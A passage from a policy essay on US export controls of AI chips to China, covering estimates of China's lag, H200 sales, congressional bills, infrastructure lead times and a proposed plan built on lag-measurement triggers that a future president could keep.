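| Worldwide chip rule, January 2025 | It depends on chips in third countries as well |
| H200 sales, December 2025 | American chips hardly affect it, because Huawei will soon supply China |
| Sacks on Kimi K3, July 2026 | It is very short, and American regulation shortens it |
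| Kratsios on Kimi K3, July 2026 | It is short because of banned chips and distillation |
| Overseas data centre rule, November 2026 | It will grow if Chinese labs can't rent chips |

The H200 decision and the November rule conflict most directly. A Chinese company with a licence can own H200s in Shanghai but may not be able to rent the same chips in Malaysia. The November rule achieves little if Huawei will soon meet China's needs. If Huawei won't, selling H200s gives away part of the lead that the rule protects.

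One possible reading that partly reconciles them is that the administration is trying to keep China one generation behind, by selling it H200s while denying it Blackwells both in China and abroad. That would be close to the policy that Sullivan abandoned in 2022. But AI labs can use many older chips in place of fewer new ones, so a generation's lead in chips guarantees a lead in computing power only if Washington also limits how many older chips China can buy.

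Trade talks probably explain some of the timing better than any estimate of the lag does. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* notes that China had answered the American controls with restrictions on critical minerals and rare earths. American manufacturers need both. When Trump met Xi in September 2026, Senate Democrats held a news conference to press Trump on export controls (Roll Call, *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet*, 2026). Granting a chip licence as a concession in trade talks can be worthwhile even if it shortens the lag, but an administration should then know by how much.

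### The bills in Congress

Congress has begun to take some of these decisions away from the president. In July 2026 lawmakers moved to add three export control bills to the annual defence bill, which has passed every year for more than half a century. Beijing denounced the three bills as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026). On 3 December Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed to include them.

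By 9 December, the House's final version of the defence bill included all three export control measures, and Congress was on track to pass it within days, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026). The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. The Match Act deals with chipmaking equipment, and the Chip Security Act would help the government trace where exported chips end up. A year earlier, Nvidia and the White House got a similar measure, the Gain AI Act, removed from that year's defence bill.

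Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, explains that the AI Overwatch Act would put the one-generation policy into law, because it would ban Blackwell sales to China but still let Washington license H200s case by case. If the ban started in December 2026 and lasted only the minimum 18 months, it would end in June 2028, seven months before the next president takes office.

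Bills on the models themselves are further from passing. On 23 July, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act with four co-sponsors, seven weeks after the first draft of the larger bill it came from (*Congress Moves at Tech Pace*). By early December Trahan had revised it. Senator Adam Schiff had proposed requiring approval before advanced models are released, and a draft called the SAFE AI Act would let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. None of these had become law.

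### What the next president inherits

A president who takes office in January 2029 may face AGI almost immediately. In the AI Futures Project's scenario without a deal, superintelligence arrives in 2030. Most of the tools available to this president will depend on work that began under Trump, Biden or earlier presidents. The last column below shows when a similar project would have to start to finish by January 2029, assuming it takes as long as the example.

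| Asset | Example | Time taken | Latest start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced chip plant | TSMC's first in Arizona, from announcement in 2020 to volume production in late 2024 | 4½ years | Mid-2024 |
| Ordinary power plant | Typical American project finished in 2023, from its request to join the grid | 5 years | Early 2024 |
| Nuclear reactor | Vogtle 3 in Georgia, from licence in 2012 to operation in 2023 | 11½ years | Mid-2017 |
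| Matching controls by allies | Dutch controls on chipmaking equipment, after the American ones of October 2022 | 11 months | Early 2028 |
| Data centre with power already available | First phase of xAI's Colossus, 2024 | 4 months | Autumn 2028 |

A chip plant ordered on this president's first day would open in mid-2033, after the term ended. AI could shorten some of these times by helping with design and permits, but pouring concrete and getting transformers and turbines would still take a while.

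Construction under the AI Action Plan has lagged behind decisions. The Wilson Center found that by 27 August 2026, thirteen months after the plan was published, agencies had completed a public document or programme for seven of its 103 recommendations and partly carried out 54. They had chosen sites for data centres and admitted some projects to a federal programme meant to speed up permits. But the audit found no finished data centre, new electricity supply or measurable cut in permitting times that resulted from the plan.

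Lab security also takes a long time to build. RAND estimated in 2024 that protecting model weights against the most capable states would take several years, so a president who wanted that protection in 2029 would need the labs to be well on their way now. Tools for verifying an agreement with China also need years of testing, including by Chinese engineers, who won't trust equipment that only Americans have examined. American research on detecting underground nuclear tests began in 1959, and the first treaty limiting the size of such tests came in 1974.

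Securing allies' cooperation takes longer than the Dutch example suggests. Washington had been lobbying the Netherlands over chipmaking machines since the first Trump administration. Allies also have less reason to pass matching rules after the United States issued and dropped its worldwide chip rule within four months.

### Decisions that can't be undone

The Commerce Department can stop issuing licences in a day, but it can't recover chips that Nvidia has already shipped. Nobody can recall model weights once a company has published them or a spy has stolen them.

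This difference is a reason to wait when it is unclear whether China will catch up anyway. Suppose, with invented numbers, that by selling chips now the United States would gain 2 if China would have caught up without them, and lose 10 otherwise. If the choice were now or never, selling would be better only if the president were more than 83% sure that China would catch up anyway. If waiting a year would settle the question and still leave half the gain, selling at once would be better only above 91%. The threshold rises whenever the government would learn something useful by waiting, which requires someone to be measuring the lag.

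Chips already sold also matter less as China's total compute grows. A sale equal to 30% of China's compute at the start of 2026 would equal 2% by January 2029 if that compute grew by a factor of 2.5 a year, but 23% if it grew by only 10% a year. So chip sales do lasting damage mainly when the other controls succeed in slowing that growth. In either case, Chinese labs would keep what they learned from using the chips.

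Restrictions can also have permanent effects. If a ban persuades Chinese companies to switch to Huawei and improve Huawei's software, some won't return to American chips when the ban is lifted. That is a reason to avoid repeatedly imposing and lifting controls, as happened with the H20, because doing so gives China more reason to build its own chips while still letting it buy American ones between bans.

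### A plan that survives an election

A plan that the next president could keep would start with a measure of China's lag that both parties accept. In 2026 officials and analysts offered figures from a few weeks to eight months or more, so each side could pick one that suited it. CAISI is the obvious body to produce this measure, since it has already tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. It should report on fixed dates rather than after Chinese launches, and include American models that labs are using but haven't released. It should also report the gap in capability and the number of copies each country can run, because the lag in months can shrink while both grow. The Wilson Center found no public record of how agencies use CAISI's results.

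The government would then say in advance which readings would change its policy. If the lag fell below three months, for example, it could move money from staying ahead to patching software and protecting infrastructure. If the lag rose above a year, American labs could delay longer for safety. The government would treat evidence that China had stolen a frontier model's weights as a lag of zero, whatever the tests showed. Announcing these responses beforehand would make it harder for a president to dismiss a bad reading by claiming that the lag never mattered.

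These triggers have to allow for measurement error. Epoch's 90% interval for Kimi K3 implies a standard error of about one month. If the true lag were six months and the trigger were set at five months, a single reading would set it off by mistake about 17% of the time. Requiring two readings in a row would reduce that to 3%, if their errors were independent, but would delay the response by one reporting period. That delay could be harmful in a fast takeoff, so the readings would have to become more frequent as AI research sped up.

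A law that takes effect when China reaches superintelligence would also need its own definition of the term, because on the day of the accord, Trump ordered agencies to say "Super Intelligence" when they mean AI of any kind.

Public tests can't measure models that Chinese labs haven't released, so the plan needs intelligence as well. The most useful facts are probably Huawei's yields, its supply of memory, the location of rented chips, and whether Beijing has begun to pool its companies' hardware. Such pooling would be the clearest sign of a crash programme. The CIA misjudged the Soviet bomb partly because it trusted one estimate of uranium reserves over evidence that contradicted it, so a second team assigned to argue that the official figure is wrong would help. Congress made a start in the defence act it passed in December 2025, which has provisions on how the military and intelligence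 agencies assess AI, according to Tech Policy Press' *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

A president who disliked the present policy could undo much of it. The accord is voluntary, and the November rule can be dropped, as the worldwide chip rule was. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, says Trump has taken control of the release of frontier models "without any explicit statutory authority from Congress". A successor could abandon that control, or use it far more aggressively, without anyone's approval.

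Laws last longer but adapt slowly. Nvidia took only about a month to produce a chip that complied with the October 2022 limits, and Congress could not have responded that quickly. Congress would do better to set in law what shouldn't change with each election, such as who measures China's lag, how often they report and which decisions need a vote, and leave the technical limits to the Commerce Department. It could also require the president to notify it before any large chip sale and wait thirty days, much as it does for major arms sales. The president could still go ahead with the sale, but would first have to state how much it would reduce the US lead.
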